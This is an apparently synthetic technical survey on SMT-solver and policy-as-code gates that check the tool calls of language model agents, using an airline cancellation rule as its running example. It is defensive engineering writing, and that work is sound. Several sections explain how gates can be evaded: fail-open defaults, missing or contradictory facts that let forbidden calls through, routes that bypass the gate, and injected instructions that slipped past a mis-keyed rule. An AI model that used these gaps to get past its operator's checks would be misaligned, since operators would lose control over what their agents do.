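# Formal verification inside the planning loop of tool-using language model agents: methods and open problems

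## How a solver check of a tool call works

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software functions that can act on the world, for example by searching for flights, canceling a reservation, or sending a payment. Formal verification means proving with mathematical logic that a program or design meets a written specification. Several research groups now combine the two by putting a checking program between the agent and its tools. They give the program the operator's rules in logical form, and it allows only actions consistent with those rules.

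The agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions, the customer's messages and the results of earlier actions. It reasons about what to do next, often by writing out intermediate steps, and then either replies to the customer or proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads again. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a paper on turning policies into automatic checks, traces this pattern to ReAct, a method that interleaves written reasoning with tool calls. Some calls only read stored data, but write calls change it, and a wrong write call can be hard to undo.

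The model only produces text, so a tool call is just a request until the software runs it, and the software does not have to run it. A gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks the call before it runs.

### Why the prompt does not enforce the policy

A policy is the operator's written rules on when the agent may use each tool. Much of the work on gates uses the airline policy from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) as its test case. Under this policy, the agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip and at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. If a traveller changes her mind about an uninsured economy ticket she booked two days ago, she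 meets none of the four conditions, and the agent should decline to cancel it.

The usual way to get the agent to decline a forbidden cancellation is to paste the policy into its prompt. Barres and colleagues do this, placing a few lines of general instruction ("always follow the policy") before the whole document. Compliance then depends on the model applying the right rule at the right moment. If it fails to, the cancellation function won't block the call, because it is a permissive tool, meaning that it runs any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes how such a function may confirm that the reservation exists, set its status to cancelled and return normally. The policy document includes the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". The forbidden cancellation therefore goes through without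 an error, and the agent may report that the job is done.

Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the airline tasks and found that 78% of its failures were of this silent kind, in which the database ends up with wrong data but no tool returns an error. By contrast, a retail cancellation tool in the same benchmark checks that the order is still pending. If it is not, the tool returns an error and leaves the database unchanged, so the agent has a chance to recover.

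Including the policy in the prompt does have some effect. When Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) removed it in *τ-bench*, the benchmark that τ²-bench extends, gpt-4o's success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so the model had been using the policy at least some of the time. The weaker gpt-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests it had barely used the policy. Violations are still common when the policy is in the prompt. Yu and colleagues counted 353 write calls by a 26-billion-parameter agent that had the airline policy in its prompt, and 66.3% of them broke at least one clause that the researchers had encoded (36.8% on a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation).

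These models are small or old. Stronger ones do better, but the problem remains. When Reddy and colleagues put four simple gates around gpt-5.2, a gate fired in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those firings were probably mistakes, since one of the four gates did very poorly in the same paper's audit, so 43 is a rough upper limit on the number of runs in which the gates caught a real violation.

### What an SMT solver does

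The gates at issue here use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". Take two constraints on whole numbers:

$$x + y = 10$$
$$x > 7$$

These two constraints are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values meets both. The solver can return x = 8 and y = 2 as evidence. Adding the constraint y > 2 makes the set unsatisfiable over whole numbers, meaning that no assignment meets all the constraints, because x must be at least 8 and y at least 3, so their sum is at least 11. If fractions are allowed, the set is satisfiable, with x = 7.5 and y = 2.5. The answer can therefore depend on whether the solver interprets the same symbols as integers, real numbers, strings or something else, and the phrase "modulo theories" refers to this dependence.

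One assignment that meets all the constraints is enough to show that they are satisfiable. "Unsatisfiable" is a much stronger result because it means that no possible assignment meets them. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial for another solver, cvc5, notes that a solver may also return "unknown", for example when the problem contains quantifiers (statements of the form "for every passenger…").

When the constraints conflict, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of them that is already contradictory. Suppose the set above also contained z = 4. The three constraints on x and y would form a core without z = 4, which plays no part in the conflict. A core need not be the smallest possible. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, minimizes cores only if the programmer turns that setting on, so an explanation built from a core may include constraints that don't contribute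 to the conflict.

### One call through the gate

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use the Z3 solver to decide whether each tool call may run. Before the agent serves any customers, they translate the policy into constraints in SMT-LIB, a standard text format for such solvers, with help from a language model guided by humans. That encoding then stays fixed, and the rest of the process is repeated at each tool call.

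Suppose the traveller with the economy ticket asks to cancel. In the airline benchmark, the current time is 15:00 on 15 May 2024, and she booked 52 hours earlier, at 11:00 on 13 May. She is upset and persuasive, and the agent proposes `cancel_reservation`. The framework intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and looks up the tool's schema, a structured description of the fields involved. A second language model then extracts the values that the constraints refer to. Some are arguments of the call, and others are facts about the case that the agent could have observed: the booking is 52 hours old, the cabin is economy, there is no insurance, the airline has not cancelled, and she has not flown any part of the trip. The framework adds each value to the encoding as a constraint, such as age = 52, and sends the whole set to Z3.

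Z3 checks whether the call, the extracted facts and the rules can all hold together. The encoding requires one of the four conditions for any cancellation, and the extracted values rule out all four, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and the call does not run. Instead of a tool result, the agent receives the unsatisfiable core, which here contains the cancellation rule and the values that conflict with it. The agent can then replan, perhaps by explaining to the customer why it cannot cancel. The framework allows at most three replanning attempts. If the customer had booked at 11:00 that same morning, the booking would be 4 hours old, Z3 would return "satisfiable", and the cancellation would go ahead.

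Because "satisfiable" means "permitted", a missing value can let a forbidden call through. If the extraction leaves out the age of the booking, the solver can satisfy the rule by setting the age to one hour, and the forbidden cancellation passes. The encoding or the code around it therefore needs an extra check that blocks the call when a value is missing.

When every value is filled in, the cancellation check is a handful of comparisons that ordinary code can do without a solver. The gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote are short Python functions that take the tool's name, the arguments and the current database and return "allow" or "reject". Yu and colleagues' gate also runs without a solver and takes microseconds. A solver additionally provides the core, which identifies the conflicting rule without anyone having to write an error message for each case. It also allows queries with some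 values deliberately left open, so a person can check whether the encoding would ever allow a particular kind of call.

### What the check guarantees

A call that the gate blocks does not run, however muddled the model's reasoning or persuasive the customer's story. No prompt can guarantee this. But the operator wants to stop every call that the *policy* forbids, and the gate guarantees that only if the encoding rules out everything the policy rules out, the facts in the query are true, and every call passes through the gate. Most of the open problems in this field come from the difficulty of meeting these three conditions.

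If the translator omits the rule about trips already under way, the encoding is underconstrained, meaning that it lacks a prohibition the policy implies. Z3 will then approve the cancellation of a half-used ticket without making any logical error, because it checks only the constraints it receives and not the English policy behind them. An encoding that is too strict produces false blocks, which are refusals of calls that the policy permits.

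The facts given to the solver can be wrong even when the encoding is perfect. Winston and colleagues use a language model to extract the values, and it can misread a date. Reddy and colleagues avoid that step by having their gates read the database directly, but some facts aren't in any database. For example, the airline policy depends on the reason for a cancellation, which the agent generally learns from the customer, who may give a false reason that qualifies for a refund.

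The third condition is known in computer security as complete mediation, which Yu and colleagues list among the principles that predate language model agents. If the agent can also reach the booking database by a route that bypasses the gate, checking the first route gives little protection. The condition also covers failures of the gate itself. Reddy and colleagues made their gate "fail-open", meaning that the call runs anyway if the gate's own code crashes, because they did not want bugs in the gate to cause new false blocks. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment on task success, but it gives up the guarantee whenever the gate crashes. The designer must also choose whether to run or block the call when the solver returns "unknown".

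Even when all three conditions are met, the gate governs only tool calls. It cannot enforce the airline policy's ban on subjective recommendations to customers, because the agent would make those in chat messages. It also cannot make the agent take an action when the policy requires one, such as transferring a customer to a human. An agent whose call is blocked may still fail the task.

### The benchmark and the measure of consistency

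Most of the numbers in this field come from τ²-bench or its predecessor τ-bench, both from the company Sierra. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. The script describes who the customer is, what they want and what they will settle for. The agent has the policy and a set of tools for using a fictional database. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Winston and colleagues count 13 tools and a policy of 1,242 words. Yao and colleagues have the same 13 tools, six of which are write tools; the other seven include a calculator and a transfer to a human agent. Barres and colleagues list only 12 in their version. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. They don't enforce many others, including the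 cancellation conditions and the baggage allowances.

The benchmark scores an agent mainly by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state. Yao and colleagues wrote the scripts so that only one outcome is right under the policy, and in some tasks that outcome involves a refusal. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to say no and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. The method is quick and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy by making the right change without first getting the customer's explicit "yes". The simulated customers also add noise. When annotators reviewed airline conversations for Barres and colleagues, 13% contained a customer error serious enough to make the task impossible.

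Yao and colleagues also introduced the measure that most later papers report. It is called pass^k, and it is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If each task gets n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a task with four successes in five runs, pass^k is 0.8 at k = 1, 0.6 at k = 2 and zero at k = 5. The better-known pass@k, from work on code generation, is the chance that *at least one* of k runs succeeds. The two measures are equal at k = 1, but pass@k rises with k while pass^k falls.

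The score at k = 1 is an average, so it hides how the failures are spread. Suppose two agents both score 50%. The first solves half of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, so its pass^4 is also 50%. The second has an even chance on every task, so its pass^4 is about 6%. An airline could learn which requests the first agent handles and route the others to people, but it could not trust any single run of the second. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini without gates went from 29.6% at k = 1 to 8.0% at k = 5. Its runs differed even though they had set the sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the model's output, to zero for both the agent and the simulated customer.

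## Writing a policy rule as constraints

### Which rules a program can check

Only part of a policy can be written as constraints. A program can check the airline rule that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" using the tool name, the reservation number in the call's arguments and the cabin class in the database. A rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before using any other tool concerns the order of calls, so the program also needs the trace, the ordered record of tool calls, arguments and results in one run. Other rules require judgment. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot determine by comparing stored values whether a customer who writes "this delay cost me a night's sleep, so what are you going to do about it?" has asked.

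To find out how many rules code can enforce, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) first looked for rules in 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents. It found that 85% contained no rule specific enough to check. In 61%, the agent gets no rules and has to rely on common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although nothing in its instructions puts safety ahead of obedience. Another 24% give only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Seven of the 80 had checkable rules, and two of them wrote the rules separately for each task. The other five had rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a narrow job, four of them in customer service. Such agents have few tools, so someone can list what each tool may do.

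Hong and colleagues then examined the rules of three benchmarks: τ²-bench, CAR-bench (an in-car voice assistant) and MedAgentBench (an assistant for medical records). MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they had language models write one. They discarded sentences that only gave information or that no agent could act on, and assessed whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

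| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share of enforceable ones that need only a check of arguments and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |

In total, 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, are enforceable. This pooled figure depends heavily on the medical policy, which supplies nearly half of the requirements and was not written by a hospital. Simple methods can enforce 95% of the enforceable requirements. These methods are checks of arguments and data, fixed output formats, a hard-coded confirmation step and canned replies. The other five requirements, all medical, need a check on the order of calls or on where information came from.

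A rule can be enforceable in form and still need someone to supply its content. For ten of the 34 medical requirements, Hong and colleagues could identify a suitable mechanism but couldn't write the check because they lacked medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

The requirements that code could not enforce fall into four groups: rules about tone, bans on made-up information, set procedures for the conversation (get the customer's details before the trip details), and rules that rely on common sense. An operator can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". But this would keep the tools blocked for the sleepless traveller above, even if she meant to ask for compensation.

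### What the simple checks achieved

Hong and colleagues tested their checks by running agents with and without enforcement. They kept the policy in the prompt in both cases. Without enforcement, the code still recorded violations but let the calls through.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
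| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

These results show no sign that guardrails make agents less useful, despite their reputation for doing so. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, but the airline gains are not, which is unsurprising with 50 tasks. The medical gain depends on the comparison, though. An agent without checks that composed its own web requests instead of using ready-made tools reached 64%, and the 67% reached with checks is not significantly better.

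With the checks switched on, violations fall to zero in every row because the checks that block the calls also define what counts as a violation. Hong and colleagues had built checks for only 23 of the 88 statements in the medical policy. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) turned the same policy into a larger set of rules and replayed the recorded runs through it. The larger set would have blocked 167 of the 300 runs that had no violations under Hong and colleagues' checks. It is hard to tell how many of those blocks are deserved, because the larger set stopped 85 of the 86 runs that tried to write anything, and Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered, not whether an agent could still do its job under them.

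### The cancellation rule in SMT-LIB

The airline's cancellation rule has several conditions but needs only a few lines of SMT-LIB:

```
(declare-datatype Reason ((health) (weather) (other)))

(declare-const age Real)               ; hours since booking
(declare-const flown Bool)             ; any flight already flown
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(declare-const business Bool)
(declare-const insured Bool)
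(declare-const reason Reason)
(declare-const allowed Bool)           ; may the agent cancel?

(assert (= allowed
  (and (not flown)
       (or (<= age 24.0)
           airline_cancelled
           business
           (and insured
                (or (= reason health)
                    (= reason weather)))))))
```

The first line creates a category with three possible values, and a reason is always exactly one of them. The `declare-const` lines introduce the variables, to which the solver may assign any values that the constraints allow. The last block is the rule. SMT-LIB puts the operator before its arguments, so `(<= age 24.0)` means that the booking is at most 24 hours old. In English, the rule is that the agent may cancel exactly when the customer has flown no part of the trip and at least one of the policy's four conditions holds, with health and weather as the reasons that insurance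 covers.

The brackets in the code put `(not flown)` outside the list of alternatives, so it applies to all of them. In ordinary English, "no flight flown and booked within 24 hours, or business class" could mean that a business-class passenger may cancel a partly used ticket.

The writer has to make other choices that the policy leaves open. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, went through the airline policy clause by clause and found 15 places where a competent agent could defend more than one reading. Several affect this rule:

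- "Within the last 24 hrs" might or might not include a booking exactly 24 hours old, and it isn't clear when the clock starts. The code uses `<=`.
- A "business flight" could be one that the customer booked in business class, or one that is in business class now. On the second reading, an economy passenger could pay for an upgrade and cancel minutes later.
- The policy's ban on cancelling once "any portion of the flight" has been flown could refer to the whole reservation or to one leg of it.
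- The four conditions might govern cancellation itself or only the refund that follows, since the policy elsewhere describes insurance as a way to get a refund.

Models answer these questions differently from run to run. In one trial of a task, GPT-5 told the customer that it could not cancel the reservation under the policy. In another trial of the same task, it described the conditions as applying to cancellation *for a refund*. Encoding the rule removes this variation because every run applies the same reading. A wrong reading would then affect every run, so the policy's owner should choose the reading, rather than whoever writes the constraints.

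### Can the call be allowed, or must it be?

Even a well-read rule can fail to block anything if the writer states only half of it. Suppose the whole policy were a single condition, that a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking. There are two natural ways to write this. The one-way rule is "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, cancellation is allowed":

```
(assert (=> (<= age 24.0) allowed))
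```

The two-way rule is "cancellation is allowed if and only if the booking is at most 24 hours old":

```
(assert (= allowed (<= age 24.0)))
```

A person who reads "you may cancel within 24 hours" assumes that you may not cancel later. The one-way rule doesn't include that restriction, so a solver can set `allowed` to true or false for a booking that is 30 hours old. Winston and colleagues found this fault in an encoding that an automated translation tool had produced, where it let forbidden cancellations through.

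Whether the fault does any harm depends on what the gate asks the solver. There are two possible queries:

- **The "can" query** adds `(assert allowed)` to the rule and the facts. If the result is satisfiable, the call runs. This is the query that Winston and colleagues use.
- **The "must" query** adds `(assert (not allowed))`. If the result is *unsatisfiable*, the call runs, because the solver has shown that no case fitting the known facts makes the call forbidden.

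The table gives the solver's answer and the gate's decision for a booking that is 10 hours old, one that is 30 hours old, and one whose age is missing.

| Rule | Age of booking | "Can" query | "Must" query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 10 hours | satisfiable: runs | unsatisfiable: runs |
| One-way | 30 hours | satisfiable: **runs** | satisfiable: blocks |
| One-way | missing | satisfiable: **runs** | satisfiable: blocks |
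| Two-way | 10 hours | satisfiable: runs | unsatisfiable: runs |
| Two-way | 30 hours | unsatisfiable: blocks | satisfiable: blocks |
| Two-way | missing | satisfiable: **runs** | satisfiable: blocks |

The bold entries are the dangerous ones. At 30 hours under the one-way rule, the "can" query succeeds because no constraint stops `allowed` from being true. When the age is missing, it succeeds under both rules because the solver can pick an age at which the call is allowed. The "must" query blocks all of these calls. When the age is missing, the solver finds a counterexample, such as a booking 30 hours old, and one counterexample is enough to block the call.

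The "must" query is also more selective than a rule that blocks whenever a value is missing, because the gate blocks only when the missing value could change the answer. Suppose, under the full cancellation rule, that a business-class customer has not flown and the age of the booking is unknown. Business class is enough to allow this cancellation at any booking age, so `(not allowed)` is unsatisfiable and the call runs.

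It does need a different kind of completeness, however. Suppose someone writes the 24-hour rule the other way round, as "allowed *only if* at most 24 hours old":

```
(assert (=> allowed (<= age 24.0)))
```

The "can" query handles this correctly, allowing the call at 10 hours and blocking it at 30. The "must" query blocks both, because nothing in the rule forces `allowed` to be true. A forgotten prohibition therefore lets forbidden calls through under the "can" query, while a forgotten permission causes false blocks under the "must" query. For a write call that is hard to undo, a false block is usually the better mistake, partly because someone will complain about it. But the "must" query doesn't catch a permission that is too broad. If the writer forgets `(not flown)` in the full rule, both queries let a customer cancel a half-used ticket.

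### Contradictions, timeouts and other cases that need a default

The "must" query has a serious failure of its own when the facts contradict each other. Suppose the program that gathers the facts finds an age of 10 hours in the conversation and 30 hours in the database, and passes both to the solver. No value of `age` meets both constraints, so the set is already unsatisfiable. Adding `(not allowed)` doesn't change that, so the gate permits the call. The gate would also permit any other call checked against the same facts, because anything follows from a contradiction.

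Rules can produce the same failure without any wrong facts. Suppose the encoding has two separate clauses:

```
(assert (=> (<= age 24.0) allowed))
(assert (=> flown (not allowed)))
```

Each constraint looks reasonable, but they conflict when a customer books a return trip at 08:00, flies out at noon, and asks to cancel at 18:00. Her booking is 10 hours old, so `allowed` must be true, but she has flown one leg, so it must also be false. A gate that relies on the "must" query alone lets her cancel.

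The remedy is to test the rules and facts for consistency before asking the "must" query. Running both queries has the same effect, and the pair of answers also tells the designer which kind of problem has come up:

| With `allowed` added | With `(not allowed)` added | Meaning | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | the call is permitted | run it |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | the call is forbidden | block it and return the conflicting rule |
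| satisfiable | satisfiable | the facts or rules do not settle it | block it and look for the missing fact |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | the facts or rules contradict each other | block it and alert a person |

The table leaves out "unknown" and timeouts. For a rule like the cancellation rule, which contains only true-or-false conditions and a comparison with a fixed number, the solver can in principle always reach a definite answer. Rules with quantifiers are less predictable, and a time limit can cut off any query. A programmer can easily set the default for these cases by accident. Code that blocks the call only when the "can" query is unsatisfiable will run it on "unknown", while code that requires the exact answer permitting the call will block it. Mondl and colleagues chose to block whenever the rule engine or the surrounding code fails, whereas Reddy and colleagues used fail-open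 gates, which let the call through on failure.

Missing facts are also a problem for gates that use no solver. In Yu and colleagues' system, each rule is either a precondition, which blocks a call until some condition holds, or a prohibition, which blocks it while some condition holds. A missing fact leaves the call blocked under a precondition but lets it through under a prohibition, so their compiler defaults to preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

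Blocking by default can keep an agent from completing honest tasks. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. In its Slack messaging tasks, one prohibition looked for an argument called `recipient`, which the tools it guarded did not take. The rule therefore never fired, and attacks succeeded through executed calls in 15 of 105 cases. Yu and colleagues replaced the condition with a broader one that checks whatever target the call names. The successful attacks stopped, but the agent's success rate on honest tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Part of that loss comes from the broader condition, which also lacks an exemption that the original had.

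### Other languages for the rules

SMT-LIB is one of several languages that research groups use to write policy rules as constraints. The languages differ in which rules are easy to write and in what a person can learn about a set of rules before using it.

| Language | Suits | Awkward for | What one can check in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB | arithmetic, categories, values left open | order of calls | whether any case of a given description would pass |
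| Cedar | who may do what to which record | order of calls | contradictory rules, rules with no effect |
| Datalog | chains of influence between events | text processing | contradictions, redundant rules, conditions for a block |
| Fixed set of code predicates | single conditions on single tools | rules that no predicate covers | rules that cannot work with the tools available |
| First-order rules over traces | order of calls, origin of values | rules about the conversation | whether every path through a plan obeys the rules |

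SMT-LIB is most useful for queries that leave some values open. To find out whether the rules ever let a customer cancel a half-used ticket, one asserts `flown` and `allowed`, leaves everything else open and runs the solver, which returns an example if such a case exists. The language has no built-in way to express the order of calls. Winston and colleagues work around this with flags, such as a true-or-false variable that records whether the agent has obtained a required piece of information. Something outside the solver has to set each flag.

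Cedar is an open-source authorization language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about which user or program may perform which action on which resource. Non-programmers can read it fairly easily, and its tools can find rules that contradict each other or have no effect. Cedar evaluates each request separately, with no memory of earlier calls, which Mondl and colleagues name as a limit on its use with agents. Yet one of their medical rules requires the agent to have already retrieved the patient's record, so code outside Cedar presumably tracks this and passes the answer in with the request.

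Datalog derives new facts from known ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses it in FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and result, along with whatever may have influenced each. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and secret data. Datalog can trace this dependence through any number of steps with a recursive rule that marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. This is clumsy to express in a language whose rules apply to one call at a time. Datalog also always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, so it never returns "unknown", although a slow evaluation could still hit a time limit.

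On the other hand, Datalog treats any fact that it cannot derive as false, which makes the wording of a rule important. Here are two ways to block cancellation of a used ticket:

```
Deny(a) :- Cancel(a), AnyFlown(a).
Deny(a) :- Cancel(a), not NoneFlown(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". When the flight record is available, the two rules agree. When it is missing, `AnyFlown` and `NoneFlown` are both false, so the `AnyFlown` version has no effect and the `NoneFlown` version blocks. In FORGE, a denial overrides any permission, and if the rules derive neither, the operator's default applies. Palumbo and colleagues can also check a policy for contradictions and redundant rules ahead of time, though these analyses are not always complete for recursive policies.

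Because plain code can express anything a programmer can compute, no tool can analyze it in general. Yu and colleagues restrict the form of rules to make them easy to check. Programmers write a fixed set of named conditions in code (34 across three domains) and record which arguments each condition reads and which tools can change it. A rule then only pairs a condition with a list of tools, so a short program can catch errors such as a rule that blocks the tool the agent needs to satisfy it. The checks cover one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Pairing conditions with tools may also be too coarse. Their encoding of "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" blocks the flight-update tool for every basic economy reservation. But the policy lets those passengers change cabin if their flights stay the same, and cabin changes use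 the same tool. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the flights in the call with the flights on record, which would take one more line in SMT-LIB.

First-order rules over traces are the natural choice when the order of calls matters. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), conditions on a single call go into the tool's contract, which lists what must be true of the inputs and what the tool guarantees about the result. Rules that relate several calls become formulas over the whole trace. The rule about flown tickets looks like this, with the notation slightly simplified:

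$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}.\ \exists c':\text{NoneFlown}.\ \ c' \prec c \ \wedge\ c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \ \wedge\ c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

One formula from He et al. requires that before every call *c* that cancels a reservation, an earlier call *c′* checked the same reservation and found that the customer had flown no part of it. Another requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot make the figure up. He et al. translate such formulas for Dafny, an automated program verifier, which can check a plan against them before the agent calls any tool.

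The sentence about flown tickets can therefore be written as either type of rule. In the SMT-LIB version, `flown` is a stored value, and the gate permits the call if the value is false, whether or not the agent ever looked it up. The trace version requires the agent to have looked it up. This catches an agent that guesses, but as written the rule accepts a lookup from any earlier point in the run, even if the first flight has taken off since. An operator who cares about both would have to write both rules, or have the gate look up the flight status itself when the call is made.

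## Translating a policy document automatically

An operator who wants a gate has to encode a whole policy document, and the obvious way to save labour is to have a language model write the constraints. Producing constraints that forbid everything the policy forbids has turned out to be much harder than producing constraints that a solver accepts. Most of the methods below still need a person to do at least some of the work of making the constraints complete.

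### Four attempts at the airline policy

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of encoding the airline policy, each a response to the failure of the one before.

The first attempt used Proof of Thought, an existing framework that prompts a model to write solver code directly and runs it in Z3. The output was full of syntax errors, undeclared symbols, and half-finished rules, so it was useless as a policy check.

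Next they added a repair loop. Whenever Z3 rejected the code, they passed the error message back to the model, which tried again. This produced valid SMT-LIB, and the model did better still when it built the constraints in Python through Z3's API. But the encoding was only 50 to 60 lines long and left out many essential rules.

They then used the Automated Reasoning tool in Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for building on language models. It produced about 600 lines, which a language model judge estimated covered around 95% of the policy. Many rules were still underconstrained, including the one-way cancellation rule, which permits early cancellations without forbidding late ones. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that the encoding blocks the right calls, since a judge checking for the 24-hour clause will find it whether or not it blocks anything.

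Winston and colleagues kept the Bedrock tool for their final encoding, added instructions that stressed tight constraints, and edited the result by hand. They defined missing variables, added conversions for timestamps and simplified declarations. They also ran the benchmark to find rules that were too weak, and fixed them. Since they later tested the gate on the same benchmark, their results probably overstate somewhat how well the encoding works, because real customers will make requests that weren't used for tuning. Their design also requires a domain expert to list, for each tool, which variables the check needs and which condition determines whether the call is allowed.

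Winston and colleagues sort the faults they found into three types. Syntax faults stop the code from running. Completeness faults are missing clauses or missing interactions between clauses. Tightness faults occur when the encoding doesn't explicitly forbid what the policy leaves unlisted, which policy writers expect readers to infer is forbidden. The repair loop dealt with the syntax faults and the Bedrock tool dealt with many of the completeness faults, but the tightness faults required manual work.

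### Why repair loops fix syntax more easily than meaning

Suppose a model writes this fragment of the cancellation rule:

```
(declare-const age Real)
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (= allowed (and (not flown) (<= age 24.0))))
```

Z3 rejects the fragment because `flown` is undeclared. The model can repair it by adding the declaration or by deleting `(not flown)`. Both versions run, but only the first still protects half-used tickets, and nothing in the loop favours it.

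If the model had never written `flown`, the solver would have reported no error. The solver's input contains the translated rules but not the English policy, so it can report a malformed rule but not a missing one.

Analysis tools can detect some errors in meaning from the code alone, by finding contradictory rules, rules that never have any effect, or unused variables. But leaving rules out never creates a contradiction and can remove one, so an encoding that is missing half the policy may well pass these checks more easily than the complete one. A repair loop needs an error signal from outside the encoding to correct errors in meaning, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get that signal.

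### The method behind the Bedrock tool

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how the AWS service works. The service splits the document into short spans. For each span, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes categories, variables and rules for them in SMT-LIB. If the code is malformed, the service returns the faulty declarations to the model with the reason for the failure.

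The software then has to join the pieces, because the model may have named the same quantity `bookingAge` in one span and `hoursSinceBooking` in another. It computes a numerical representation of each variable's meaning, merges variables whose representations are close, and renames variables that share a name but not a meaning. A wrong merge may not cause an error message, since the rules can still run with two different things treated as one. The number of rules and variables also makes such mistakes hard to spot by eye. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules over 1,968 variables.

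A person can then check the result in several ways. A linter (a program that looks for suspicious code) lists unused variables and contradictory rules. The person can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in stilted English that the software produces from templates, which avoids the risk of a language model paraphrasing them wrongly. The person can also write test questions with expected answers, or judge whether the outcomes are right in cases that the solver generates from the encoding.

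An and colleagues built the service to check a chatbot's statements about a policy, not tool calls. The service approves a statement only if the rules and the stated circumstances force it to be true, which is the "must" query. The one-way 24-hour rule does no harm under that query, but Winston and colleagues used the encoding with a "can" query. The trouble they found with weak rules therefore came partly from a mismatch between the encoding and the query. Anyone who moves an encoding from one system to another needs to check which query the original system used.

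An and colleagues tested the service with automatic encodings that nobody had vetted. They ran it three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs adapted from ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on conditions. Their main figure is a "soundness" of 99.4%, defined as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, so it means little without recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was 14.9%. Of the service's 179 approvals, 10 were wrong. These errors come from two translations, because the service has to turn both the policy document and each answer into logic.

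They also compared an unvetted encoding of Ryanair's refund policy with one that people had revised over several hours. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the questions were held out from the revision, so the gain on new questions could be smaller. The revisers spent some of those hours deciding what the policy means. For example, the policy offers a possible refund when a flight is at least five hours late, but it doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the flight anyway still qualifies, and no error signal can supply an answer that isn't in the document.

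### Tests written from the policy

Example cases can supply a signal that a solver lacks. The pipeline in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) turns a policy document, tool descriptions and a data schema into guards written in ordinary program code. A model first collects the policy passages that apply to each tool. It splits compound rules into single conditions, sets aside any that a check before the tool call could not enforce, and writes examples of requests that comply with or violate each rule. The pipeline then converts the examples into test programs, and a model writes and revises the guard until the code passes a type checker and the tests, or until the attempts run out.

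A guard that omits the 24-hour limit will fail a test in which an economy passenger cancels after two days, so the loop can repair semantic errors. But the tests and the guard come from the same list of rules, so if the model leaves a rule off that list, the rule will have no code and no test to reveal the omission.

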